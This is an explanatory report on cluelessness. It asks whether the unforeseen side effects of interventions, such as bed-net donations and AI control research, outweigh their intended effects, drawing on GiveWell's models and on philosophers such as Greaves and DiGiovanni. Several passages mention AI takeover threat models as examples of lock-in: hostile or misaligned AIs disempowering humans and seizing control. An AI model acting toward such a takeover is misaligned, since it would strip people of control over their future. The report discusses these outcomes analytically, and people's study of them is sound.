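# When side effects outweigh the intended effect: judging interventions aimed at long-run outcomes such as lock-in

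## What off-target effects are and how they can dominate a total

Anyone who acts to improve the world also changes things they did not set out to change. A donor who pays for insecticide-treated bed nets wants fewer children to die of malaria. If the nets work, the donation also changes the size of the next generation, and it may change how hard local people press their government for health care. Philosophers ask whether effects like these, summed over centuries, outweigh the intended one. If they do, a person who cares about all consequences, however distant, may be unable to tell whether an intervention that looks good does more good than harm. The question matters most to effective altruists, who try to find where money and careers do the most good.

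Two cases come up often. One is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a UK charity that funds mosquito nets, typically in sub-Saharan Africa. The other is an attempt to prevent a bad lock-in event, meaning an event after which some large feature of the long-run future is very hard to change. Examples include human extinction and the start of permanent rule by a single group. One much-discussed attempt is work on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of possibly hostile AI systems without letting them do damage. The people who do it want to lower the chance that AIs permanently take power from humans.

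The intended effect of the nets is probably a very small part of their total effect. Averting a child's death gains about sixty years of life, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves estimated in an October 2020 talk, and the other effects could continue for thousands of generations. With AI control, the side effects could last just as long as the intended one. Control research could make AI companies complacent or feed a race that ends in war. The intended effect may therefore not make up most of the total, even though a future under human rather than AI rule is itself a long-run effect.

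### The target effect and everything else

The bookkeeping is simple. Pick an alternative, such as keeping the money, and call the difference the intervention makes, compared with that alternative, its total effect. Then:

total effect = target effect + off-target effect 1 + off-target effect 2 + …

An intervention's target effect is the one it is meant to have, such as preventing a child's death or lowering the chance that AI disempowers humans. An off-target effect, or side effect, is any other difference the intervention makes, good or bad, foreseen or not.

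Greaves divides off-target effects into knock-on effects and side effects. Knock-on effects result from the intended effect. For example, more years in school may lead to a richer country. Side effects are those the intervention causes in some other way, as when a foreign-funded clinic weakens the pressure on a government to build its own. Using "side effect" for both kinds is simpler and doesn't change the total.

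Since every term on the right is a difference, anything that would happen either way cancels out. If something worth Z happens under both A and B, then (A + Z) − (B + Z) = A − B. A donor choosing between AMF and a savings account can ignore the nets that other people will fund whatever the donor chooses.

Much less drops out than one might expect, though. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who said he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had consequences that nobody at the time could have guessed. So did every earlier decision that affected whether Kühberger's parents met, or when they conceived him. Ordinary acts change who meets whom and when, and those changes lead to others.

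The alternative must also be specific. Mogensen compares AMF with Make-A-Wish, a US charity that arranges treats for critically ill children. The target effect of giving to AMF instead is the lives saved minus the wishes forgone, and the side effects of granting wishes are subtracted from the total.

### Three ways to dominate

Shares are hard to interpret when effects have opposite signs. For example, a target effect of +10 is −50% of a total of −20. People tend to say instead that the side effects "dominate", which can mean at least three things. In the example of each, the target effect is +10, in any unit.

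Suppose first that an intervention has an intended effect of +10 and one side effect, which is either +1000 or −1000 at even odds. The total will be +1010 or −990, so the side effect dominates it. But the intended effect still decides the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Half of 1010 plus half of −990 is +10. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an essay in an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the example of saving a stranger's life, which might happen to cause or prevent a genocide thousands of years from now. It would be odd to expect one more than the other, so someone who goes by expected value can set both aside.

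Now suppose that the intended effect has an expected value of +10 and the side effect has an expected value of −30. The side effect dominates the total, which is −20, and a careful analyst who included it would reject the project. If the side effect were instead worth +30, it would still dominate, but the total would be +40 and most of the good the donor did would be unintended.

The hard case is a side effect whose expected value could reasonably be anything from −30 to +40. The total then lies between −20 and +50, so its sign is undetermined. More careful arithmetic can't settle it, because the evidence does not favour one number in the range over the others. Greaves thinks the nets are like this. She argues that the effects missing from charity evaluations are likely to outweigh the measured ones even in expected value, and she describes herself as "thoroughly clueless" about whether they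 are good or bad. She calls the general predicament complex cluelessness, which means having weighty reasons on both sides about an act's total consequences and no justified way to balance them.

A large gamble does not necessarily leave the sign of the total undetermined. The gamble at even odds involved a thousand units either way but still had one clear expected value, whereas a much smaller side effect with unknown odds has none. A wide range of possible expected values does not by itself put the sign in doubt either. If the side effect's expected value lay anywhere between −5 and +1000, the total would lie between +5 and +1010, and the donor should go ahead despite knowing almost nothing about the size of the benefit. The sign is in doubt only if the range for the side effects extends below −10, because they could then outweigh the target effect of +10.

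Most of the dispute over bed nets and lock-in is about cases where we can't tell whether the side effects are good or bad overall. Hardly anyone denies that side effects dominate the outcome, but people who agree on this can still disagree about whether a donor has reason to give.

Decision theorists use "dominate" in almost the opposite sense. They say one option dominates another when it does better however you look at the problem, which settles the choice between them. In this report, side effects dominate a total when they far outweigh the option's other effects, which may leave the choice unsettled.

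### When no single probability is justified

A range like −30 to +40 can come from uncertainty about a probability. Suppose the side effect of a net donation, perhaps its effect on later population, will be worth either +50 or −50. If the chance of the good result is 90%, the expected value is 45 − 5 = +40. If it is 20%, the expected value is 10 − 40 = −30. A donor whose evidence only narrows the chance to between 20% and 90% is left with the whole range.

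Philosophers model such a state of mind with a representor, the set of all probability distributions that are reasonable given a person's evidence. This donor's representor has one distribution for a 20% chance, another for 21%, and so on up to 90%. An option's imprecise expected value is the range of expected values it has across the representor. With the target effect included, the net donation's imprecise expected value is −20 to +50. The total is zero at a 40% chance, so if the donor could find evidence that ruled out chances of 40% or less, the whole range would be positive.

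A person with a representor needs a rule for choosing. Most writers on this problem start from maximality, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the representor. The nets do worse than keeping the money at a 20% chance and better at 90%, so under maximality the donor has no preference. This is different from judging the two equally good, which, as Mogensen notes, would require equal expected values on every distribution. If the options were equally good, one extra unit of benefit from the nets would decide the choice. Here an extra unit moves the range to −19 to +51, so the donor still has no preference.

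Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that showing an intervention is better than doing nothing does not show that it is better than the other things one might do. This surprises people who look for "robustly positive" interventions. Suppose a modest project is worth +1 on every distribution, while the net donation is worth between −20 and +50, depending on the distribution. The modest project is better than doing nothing, and the net donation is not. But the modest project is not better than the net donation, because on some distributions the donation is worth up to 49 more.

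When comparing options using ranges, effects common to both options cancel if one subtracts one option from the other under each distribution and then takes the range of the differences, but they may not cancel if one works out each option's range separately and compares the ranges. Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) gives an example with two options and four distributions, and adds the same background Z to both options.

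| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A + Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B + Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| A − B, with or without Z | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |

By the midpoints of the ranges, A ranks above B, but it ranks below B when Z is present in both. Maximality gives no preference in either case. A critic had raised this kind of reversal as an objection to a midpoint rule that Vinding was exploring. Vinding replied that it may be less of a defect than it looks, because the choice concerns expectations about whole outcomes, and Z is part of those. His position is reasonable, but it means we can no longer compare interventions by looking only at what they change.

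Unawareness widens the ranges further. It means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities, or having conceived of them only in coarse outline. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, for example, may never have considered that public sympathy for AIs could help hostile ones take over. DiGiovanni's example of a coarse outline is the hypothesis that a misaligned superintelligence (one far more capable than humans, with goals its makers did not intend) seizes control. This covers both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans one per cent. One reasonable distribution gives the first future a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, while another reverses the weights. If the two futures are worth 0 and 100, the hypothesis is worth 20 on one distribution and 80 on the other, even for someone who is certain that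 a takeover will happen. There is also a catch-all, the set of possible worlds that none of the listed hypotheses covers.

### Lock-in and two kinds of robustness

A lock-in event leads into an attractor state, a long-lasting condition of the world. For example, if AIs seized power, the seizure would be the event and the centuries of AI rule after it would be the state. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) calls such conditions "persistent states". DiGiovanni's working list names three. In all three, a civilisation from Earth colonises space, but under different values: those of AIs that have disempowered humans, those of relatively benevolent humans, or those of relatively malevolent humans. Everything else goes into a catch-all category.

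When an intervention aims to prevent a bad lock-in, such as an AI takeover, its long-run value counts as part of the target effect. By contrast, the long-run consequences of saving a child with a bed net fall outside the target effect, because the donor's aim was the child's survival. This classification is partly a matter of labels and doesn't change the total, but it explains why the intended share can look tiny for nets and large for lock-in work before anyone has compared the actual uncertainties.

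DiGiovanni, who credits the framework to Anni Leskelä, asks whether an intervention on an attractor state has outcome robustness and implementation robustness. An intervention has outcome robustness if the intended state is better than the alternative on every reasonable way of valuing the two. He doubts that even a future in which humans rather than misaligned AIs colonise space passes this test, because some humans have frightening values and both descriptions are so coarse. An intervention has implementation robustness if one can rely on it to move the world towards the intended state and not into a worse one. Safety research could fail this test by making companies complacent and so raising the chance of an AI takeover, which would make the target effect itself negative. It could also lower that chance as planned but raise the chance of a great-power war fought with new weapons of mass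 destruction, and only this second kind of failure is strictly an off-target effect.

Hardly anyone doubts that saving a child's life is good, and randomised trials give good evidence that interventions of this sort have the effect donors want. Almost all of the doubt about nets is therefore about their off-target effects. With an intervention on lock-in, there may also be doubt about whether its target is valuable and whether it pushes in the right direction.

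### DiGiovanni's thesis

DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, briefly described the connection between the two cases in August 2026, during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Before the event, a competition for essays against his arguments had drawn 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). In an essay that shared second place, Vinding favoured capacity-building, which means increasing the resources, knowledge or influence of people who will act later.

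DiGiovanni, one of the three judges, replied that any concrete capacity-building strategy very plausibly has large off-target effects on lock-in events, among other things. If so, he argued, such strategies "inherit the non-robustness" of attempts to steer lock-in directly. He added that the reasons are much the same as those for which off-target effects seem to dominate donations to AMF. The same reasoning applies to any strategy with large and poorly understood effects on lock-in events. DiGiovanni allows that a good argument about two specific options could defeat the claim, though he sets a high burden of proof. Vinding agrees that the off-target effects are large but denies that they prevent one option from being better than another in expectation.

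Suppose the difference between a good and a bad lock-in is worth a million units, and a strategy has a target effect of +10. Changing the probability of the good lock-in by one in a hundred thousand would then matter as much as the target effect. If the evidence allows a change of up to one in ten thousand in either direction, the side effect lies between −100 and +100, and the total between −90 and +110. If the evidence could rule out a decrease of more than one in two hundred thousand, the total would be at least +5, and the strategy would be better than doing nothing under every probability distribution the evidence allows. The thesis therefore depends both on the enormous stakes of lock-in and on nobody being able to put limits that tight on such a small change in probability.

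## Counting the side effects that can be measured

Every estimate that charity evaluators publish involves side effects, and they usually count the ones they can put a number on and leave out the rest. The best-known example is GiveWell, a US organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed to programmes in its 2025 reporting year will save 86,000 lives. It will soon guide much more money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put two large funders' commitments to its recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. The funders are Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

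### From the price of a net to the cost of a life

GiveWell's newest full calculation for AMF covers a net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell published it in July 2026 to explain a $9.6 million grant from August 2025 (GiveWell, 2026).

The calculation starts with the cost of protecting one young child. Providing a net costs about $6, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), but some nets go unused and most people who sleep under nets are older than five. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives the calculation for Uganda, where nets cost $4.25 each, households used 63% of them, 1.8 people slept under each net in use, and 17% of the population was under five. That makes 0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.19 young children per net, or about $22 per child.

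For Ituri the figure is $24, so $9.6 million reaches 400,000 children under five. GiveWell thinks 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway. The nets give the others 1.5 years of protection on average. Malaria kills about 1.1% of young children there each year, counting deaths in which it is an indirect cause, and the nets prevent half of those deaths:

400,000 × 0.76 × 1.5 × 0.011 × 0.5 ≈ 2,500 deaths averted

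That is one death for every $3,800. The death rate is the least certain number. GiveWell's range for it is 0.44% to 1.8%, which covers only the middle half of what its staff consider likely.

GiveWell estimates the effect on deaths from randomised trials, assuming that deaths fall in proportion to malaria cases. A 2018 review by the Cochrane network found that people offered nets had 45% fewer cases. Only about 70% of them used the nets, so GiveWell divides 45% by 0.7 and gets a 64% reduction for those who did. For Uganda, it then reduced that figure in turn by 11% for insecticide resistance, 5% for possible flaws in the trials, and 5% for differences between the trials and today's campaigns, which left 51%.

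Nets prevent far more cases of malaria than deaths, and GiveWell thinks children who avoid malaria earn slightly more as adults. It relies on two studies of eradication campaigns, one in the southern United States in the 1920s and one in India in the 1950s. Taken at face value, they imply that each childhood case avoided raises adult income by 2.15%. GiveWell cuts this by 70%, because the studies were not randomised, concern events long ago and give no evidence of gains for women. It then cuts the remainder by 10%, because nets suppress the parasite less thoroughly than eradication did. The resulting income gain of 0.6% starts about ten years after the net arrives and lasts for a forty-year career.

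GiveWell uses moral weights to add lives and income together. In 2023 it gave a weight of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year, 116 to averting the death of a child under five, and 73 to averting the death of someone older. In Ituri, young children's lives make up 63% of the benefit, older people's lives 17%, and later income 21% (rounded).

Finally, GiveWell compares the grant with a benchmark, which its earlier reports describe as giving cash to poor people. The grant is 9 times as cost-effective as the benchmark if only young children's lives are counted, and about 14 times with the other two benefits. GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and harms outside the core model. It subtracts 25% for problems specific to the charity and the place, such as nets that go missing where fighting prevents monitoring, and about 5% for effects on other funders. The result is 16 times the benchmark,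 or $3,700 per life saved. The cost per life is close to the earlier $3,800 because it now includes older people's lives, which roughly make up for the deductions.

GiveWell has since made its largest grant, $276 million for nets across the DRC from 2027 to 2029. It again estimates the cost-effectiveness at 16 times the benchmark, and expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100 (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026).

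### How side effects enter the estimate

If the target effect of a net is to save a young child's life, then more than a third of the benefit in Ituri comes from side effects even before the adjustments. GiveWell models the two largest, older people's lives and later income, in the same detail as the target effect. It handles smaller ones with percentages. These are the 2023 figures for Uganda:

| Effect | Change to the estimate |
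|---|---|
| Treatment costs and lost work avoided | +20% |
| Non-fatal malaria illness prevented | +9% |
| Short-term anaemia prevented | +9% |
| Stillbirths prevented | +9% |
| Extra income that people invest | +3% |
| Other mosquito-borne diseases prevented | +2% |
| Less immunity in children who avoid early infection | −4% |
| Extra nets going to areas with less malaria | −15% |
| Three technical corrections, combined | +5% |
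| Total | +38% |

GiveWell calls these rough best guesses. It uses the same 20% figure for treatment costs at all its top child-health charities because separate calculations gave similar results. The deduction for immunity is small because studies that followed children for several years after net trials found that the gains in survival lasted.

Nets also kill mosquitoes that would have bitten the neighbours. Most of the trials assigned whole villages to receive nets or not, so their results include some of this protection. But when GiveWell divides by the share of people using nets, it credits the entire effect to the users. That would mislead if people used nets much more or less today than in the trials, though GiveWell thinks the difference is small. More than seven years ago, GiveWell also reviewed studies of how cash transfers affect people living near recipients and concluded, very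 tentatively, that the good and bad effects were "minimal on net".

Mosquitoes have become more resistant to insecticide since the trials of nets, most of which took place in the 1990s, so GiveWell lowers its estimate of how well nets work. It attributes 73% of a net's protection to the insecticide and 27% to the physical barrier. Tests in Uganda suggested that the standard insecticide killed only 38% as many mosquitoes as in the trials, so a standard net would work 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.38 ≈ 55% as well. Newer nets with an added chemical recover most of the loss, so GiveWell deducted only 11% for Uganda. This deduction corrects the target effect for resistance that already exists. Handing out more nets probably also speeds up future resistance. GiveWell leaves this side effect out of its estimate and expects newer kinds of net to limit the damage.

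The adjustment for other funders can be large. If GiveWell pays for nets that the Global Fund, a big international health funder, would have bought anyway, its money in effect pays for whatever the Global Fund does instead. For Uganda, GiveWell put the chance of this at 40% and thought the alternative spending would do about a fifth as much good as the nets, so the expected loss was 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the benefit. In Ituri, after cuts to US foreign aid had left other funders short of money, GiveWell put the chance at 5%, and the deduction was 4%.

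This covers only the campaign in question. In *Against Malaria Foundation*, its account of a $96 million grant from December 2024, GiveWell said it had not explicitly considered how its grants might change other funders' plans in the longer term. That gap matters more now because, with the $276 million grant, GiveWell will provide about two-thirds of the money for net campaigns in the DRC. GiveWell lists other funders' reaction among its main uncertainties.

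### What GiveWell leaves out

GiveWell excludes an effect if it doesn't know how to interpret it, expects it to be very small, or has counted it elsewhere. Its list for nets includes fires, allergic reactions, people fishing with the nets, and harm to private net sellers, most of which GiveWell judges minor. Parents may also have fewer children when more survive, but GiveWell leaves this out of its cost per life saved because how much the change matters depends on one's ethics. The list has no entry for national politics, farmed animals or the size of later generations.

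More than nine years ago, in *How GiveWell uses cost-effectiveness analyses*, GiveWell wrote that "in general, we exclude flow-through effects from our model" because it was unsure how best to account for them. Flow-through effects are indirect effects that spread through society, such as faster economic growth because fewer children fall ill. The statement still holds for effects on the wider society and on later generations. GiveWell counts a survivor's life and a healthier child's wages, but not how more survivors or higher wages affect the country. The statement is too sweeping for the current net estimate, which counts income up to fifty years ahead, the share of it that goes to other family members, and the reactions of other funders. It was a little too sweeping even when written, since GiveWell was already counting later income from treating children for worms and had just added an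 adjustment for displaced funders.

### The case for stopping there

Someone can check a measured effect and find it wrong. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026) describes how GiveWell tested its estimate against a national household survey before making the grant. Provinces of the DRC hold their net campaigns at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after it. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that in rural areas with a lot of malaria, mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a campaign. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14%.

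The match is encouraging, but the survey alone doesn't rule out no effect in that first year, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. A bigger survey could still settle the question within a few years, which isn't possible for effects in the twenty-third century.

Large differences between programmes also make small errors less important. In that old post, GiveWell said it looked for differences of at least two to three times, because it couldn't be sure that smaller ones were real. At the time of the $276 million grant, it was funding programmes at least 6 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. If the whole 53% adjustment for Ituri were a mistake, the estimate would fall from 16 to about 10 times the benchmark, still well above 6. The argument is much weaker for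 ranking the top charities against each other. For money directed in 2022 to 2024, GiveWell estimated an average of $5,500 per life saved for AMF and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, which is less than the two-to-three-times difference it looked for.

Speculative terms could also swamp the evidence. An evaluator who funds whatever has the highest estimate will tend to pick programmes whose estimates are too high by luck, a problem statisticians call the optimizer's curse, and noisier estimates make it worse. The main remedy in GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) is to shrink results that rest on weak evidence. One trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. If GiveWell added guesses about the next few centuries to every estimate, its ranking would mostly reflect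 those guesses.

This is a good reason not to take such guesses at face value, but it isn't a reason to think the effects are small. An effect worth a million units would still be worth a thousand after a 99.9% discount, and no discount of this kind can turn a harm into a benefit. GiveWell accepts that its adjustments can't show whether it has modelled the right things.

### Hurford's example

*Five Ways to Handle Flow-Through Effects*, a 2016 essay by the effective altruism researcher Peter Hurford, describes the options. An evaluator can ignore these effects, adjust for them with an informed guess, weight them by confidence in a model, or research them. The fifth option is to favour causes that seem unlikely to do harm however the effects turn out, such as international cooperation, though these may also achieve very little. An evaluator can combine these options. GiveWell, for example,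 ignores distant effects, guesses at many of the nearer ones, and discounts the income gains because the evidence for them is weak.

Hurford illustrates the weighted model with invented numbers. Suppose AMF has a short-term effect of +1, a medium-term effect of +10, and a long-term effect of either +100 or −100, depending on whether economic development turns out to be good or bad for the world. If the chance that it is good is 60%, the long-term effect has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20. The plain total is then:

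1 + 10 + 20 = 31

The least certain term makes up almost two-thirds of the total, while the effect an evaluator can measure best makes up about 3%. Changing the 60% figure would affect the total far more than any improvement in the malaria data. At 50% the total falls to 11, and below about 44% it is negative.

Hurford then adjusts the total of 31 for confidence. If we are ten times as confident in the short-term figure as in the medium-term one, and twice as confident in the medium-term figure as in the long-term one, we can divide the second term by 10 and the third by 20. The total becomes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and no single term dominates. It would then turn negative only if the chance that development is good fell below 30%.

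The justification for the weights is less clear. The 60% already reflects uncertainty about whether development is good, so dividing by 20 for low confidence may count the same doubt twice. The division makes sense if we have reason to think that 100 is an exaggeration, as GiveWell does with the income studies. GiveWell could compare those studies with other research and check whether the implied gains fit Africa's economic growth since 2000. We have little to check an estimate of development's effect on the far future against, and Hurford warns that the method could wrongly shrink a very important effect.

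GiveWell's figures are best read as a ranking by benefit to people over roughly the next fifty years. GiveWell sometimes calls its main outcomes a good proxy for a programme's overall impact. Its evidence doesn't support that claim if "overall" includes every later consequence, because no part of the calculation tests it. How much this matters depends on which options a donor is comparing. Nets and vitamin A supplements both save young children in poor countries, so many of their unmeasured effects are probably similar and would largely cancel. Much less would cancel if the donor were choosing between nets and keeping the money, or between nets and research on AI control.

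## The view that unforeseen effects cancel out or fade

GiveWell's figures for nets cover about fifty years. Many people think little is lost by stopping there. Some say the later effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. Others say the later effects fade to almost nothing. The best case for neglecting them is that chance effects cancel out and effects with a definite direction fade.

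### Lenman's objection and the reply from indifference

The British philosopher James Lenman made the problem well known with *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He argued against consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend only on consequences. We can foresee very few of the consequences of what we do, so Lenman concluded that we can't use them to decide how to act. The problem also affects other moral theories, because any plausible one gives consequences some weight.

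Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) shows how fast unforeseen effects grow. Someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them get in other people's way at slightly different moments than they otherwise would have. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm reaches the egg. Everything the resulting child does, and everything that follows from it, is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

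Thousands of good and bad effects do not add up to roughly nothing. Suppose a good deed is worth +10 and has 10,000 later effects, each worth +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. The running total is a random walk, and its average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is about 80. The later effects outweigh the good deed about 46% of the time, and nearly 50% of the time if there are a million of them. Greaves accepts that we can't have much more than 50% confidence that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

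The expected value is still +10, though, as with a single gamble at even odds. This is the standard reply to Lenman, and it holds only if the probabilities are equal. If a distant effect were slightly more likely to follow from helping than from walking on, it would no longer cancel out in the expected value.

The usual reason for thinking the probabilities are equal is the principle of indifference, under which we should give possibilities the same probability when our evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects this principle, as do many other philosophers. Suppose you know only that I am about to take a book from my shelf and that its cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of one half. If they are red, blue, green, yellow and so on, red gets a much smaller probability, so the principle gives conflicting answers depending on how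 we divide up the possibilities.

Greaves thinks giving up all reasoning of this kind would be an overreaction. Medical statisticians often start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before any data come in, and patients who trust the results rely on it too. The symmetry is also much clearer in the case of the old lady than in the case of the book. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which walking on does.

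Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, answers Lenman differently, using statistical theory. She argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which gives us a reason to follow them even if we can't trace the effects of any single act. This avoids the puzzle about the book, but it requires evidence about the pattern's consequences. For nets, we have evidence about child deaths and some about later income, but none about effects in the year 2500.

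### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. A case is complex when the reasons on each side concern systematic tendencies, which have no exact counterparts to cancel them.

Her main example is bed nets, whose most obvious systematic side effect is on the size of the population. If the population grows as a result, there are serious arguments that this is good and serious arguments that it is bad. These arguments don't cancel out just because we are unsure which side is right. The case for thinking the world overpopulated rests on different facts from the case for thinking it underpopulated, and no sensible principle requires us to have 50% confidence in a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

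*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) uses the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causal links. A link is insensitive if it would survive changes in the surrounding circumstances, and sensitive if small changes would break it. The link between saving children and the number of people alive is fairly insensitive. If helping an old lady leads to a dictator, that link is extremely sensitive, because it depends on countless accidents of timing. Friederich also argues that the worry about complex cluelessness can be reduced for attempts to do good in the near term.

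*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an EA Forum essay with the same title as Lenman's article, treats saving a child as an ordinary act whose foreseeable effects are all short-term, not as a case of complex cluelessness, and defends the expected-value reply for it. We do seem to face simple cluelessness about whether the child will grow up to be a tyrant or a great scientist. But the child will also eat, work and perhaps become a parent, and we know roughly how people who do those things affect others. I find it hard to see how these effects could count as unforeseeable noise when a campaign saves thousands of children.

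### Whether any act is a simple case

Even helping an old lady across the road may not be a case of simple cluelessness. In August 2026, someone asked DiGiovanni whether anything he had ever done, such as breathing, was better than the alternative on purely impartial grounds, counting all the expected consequences. He answered, "I think no", and added that this seems like common sense once one recognizes how much larger off-target effects are than everything else. He linked to a paper on how simple cluelessness is "fake".

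*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (probably Yim 2019), a four-page reply to Greaves, argues that supposedly simple cases often turn out to be complex on closer inspection. An old lady who is helped by a stranger may tell her grandchildren about it. Children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable, and some may join the effective altruism movement and give to charities like AMF. Helping her would then have a systematic tendency to cause the sort of donation that Greaves is clueless about. There is no equally plausible story in which walking past an old lady makes her grandchildren more generous.

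Other stock examples fail in the same way. If a couple tries for a baby on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, they may not conceive at all that month, because an egg survives for only 12 to 24 hours after ovulation. The example assumes that the choice affects only which child they have, and that we have no idea which child would be better for the world.

Yim's argument is convincing as a claim about acts, because almost anything one does to other people probably has some systematic effect on what happens later. But the distinction still applies to individual effects. The dictator story cancels against its counterpart, while the grandchildren's generosity has to be counted. Even then, an effect with a definite direction may be too small to put the sign of the total in doubt. The chance that a grandchild donates to AMF because of one kind stranger must be minute. The sign would be as doubtful in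 the old lady's case as it is for the nets only if a donation's very long-run effects were uncertain and so enormous that they still mattered when multiplied by that chance.

### How symmetry breaks

An intervention may also have many effects that nobody has thought of. In *Cluelessness*, a summary of his case, DiGiovanni (2026) credits William MacAskill and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares with the view that, because we don't know whether these effects are good or bad overall, we should treat them as cancelling out in expectation.

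DiGiovanni replies that we can't assume unforeseen effects still cancel out once we discover one of them. The discovery should change what we expect of the rest, and the reasons for becoming more optimistic about them may not exactly balance the reasons for becoming more pessimistic.

Drawing balls from an urn illustrates how this can happen. Let each undiscovered consideration about a campaign for the welfare of digital minds be a ball, white if it favours the campaign and black if it counts against it. Suppose the campaigners draw a black ball by discovering that public sympathy for AIs could help hostile ones take over. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, ten white and nine black are left, so the next is slightly less likely to be black (47%). But if the campaigners had no idea of the mix and thought every proportion of black balls equally likely, drawing one black ball raises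 the chance that the next is black to two-thirds. Before the draw, that chance was 50% in both models. The draw lowers it in one and raises it in the other, and nobody knows which model is more like the real world.

A good reply is that, by the rules of probability, a person can't expect in advance that new evidence will raise an estimate, or that it will lower it. Someone who has drawn no balls should therefore still say 50%. That is correct, but everyone who works on these questions has already drawn several. DiGiovanni adds that an estimate can also change in an ambiguous direction. Each distribution in a representor obeys the rule, but after a discovery some give a higher estimate than before and others a lower one.

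How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the campaign has a target effect of +10 and one more consideration is still to come, worth 20 units for or against. It adds about 1 to the expected value on the first model and subtracts about 7 on the second, so the campaign is worthwhile either way. If the consideration is worth 1,000 units, the total is about +63 on the first model and −323 on the second. The asymmetry refutes the claim that ignorance guarantees a balance, but it doesn't show that the imbalance is large enough to change the answer in any given case.

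### Effects many steps away

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has defended the rule of thumb that strategies based on simple arguments should tend to do better than those based on long chains of reasoning, because each extra step is another place the argument can go wrong. If effects many steps away deserve little weight, we can estimate an intervention's value fairly well from the effects closest to it.

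DiGiovanni asks why we should believe that any such rule tracks the total consequences. One possible reason is that effects many steps away average out. This is true of the random ones, but an effect can be many steps away and still have a systematic tendency, as Yim's story about the grandchildren illustrates. To claim that these systematic effects also average out is to repeat the symmetry argument.

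The other possible reason is that many-step effects are too unlikely to matter, even when added together. If each step in a story has an even chance of happening, a five-step story has a 1 in 32 chance of coming true, and a ten-step story has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. This is why it is sensible to ignore most elaborate stories about how a donation might end in disaster.

There are many more long causal stories than short ones. If every effect has three possible further effects, each with a one-in-two chance of happening, there are 3 one-step stories and 3⁵ = 243 five-step stories. We should expect 1.5 of the one-step stories to come true, and 243 ÷ 32 ≈ 7.6 of the five-step stories. The combined weight of distant effects shrinks only if the number of branches at each step, multiplied by the chance that each one holds, is below one, or if the effects get smaller fast enough to make up for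 it. I don't know of any evidence that settles whether either condition holds, but the number of branches seems unlikely to be small, since acts change who is born.

Some important side effects are also only a step or two removed from the intervention. In a discussion thread on the EA Forum, one participant compared giving a tenth of one's income to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, with spending it on a holiday. The participant noted that the donation might lead to an unstable world order and a third world war, or that the donor, had they gone on holiday, might have trodden on a butterfly that will now cause a tornado, but thought that no plausible probabilities for such stories would change which option is better. Another participant replied with less exotic worries, including that people who are better off eat more farmed animals. That argument has about as few steps as the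 argument that the donation improves health.

### Whether effects fade

Distant effects might still die out even if they neither balance out nor become too unlikely to matter. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that after a while an act leaves only trifling differences spread over a wide area. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that remote consequences shrink towards zero like the "furthermost ripples on a pond". Greaves rejects this view using the example of helping an old lady. The number of people whose identity depends on whether someone helped her will grow with every generation.

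Her argument decisively refutes Moore and Smart's view as a claim about what actually happens. It is less damaging if we care about expected value, because the changes in who is born can go on forever and still cancel in expectation. Only the systematic effects, such as a larger population or weaker demand for public clinics, would have to fade. Whether they do is at least partly an empirical question, and economists have studied a closely related one.

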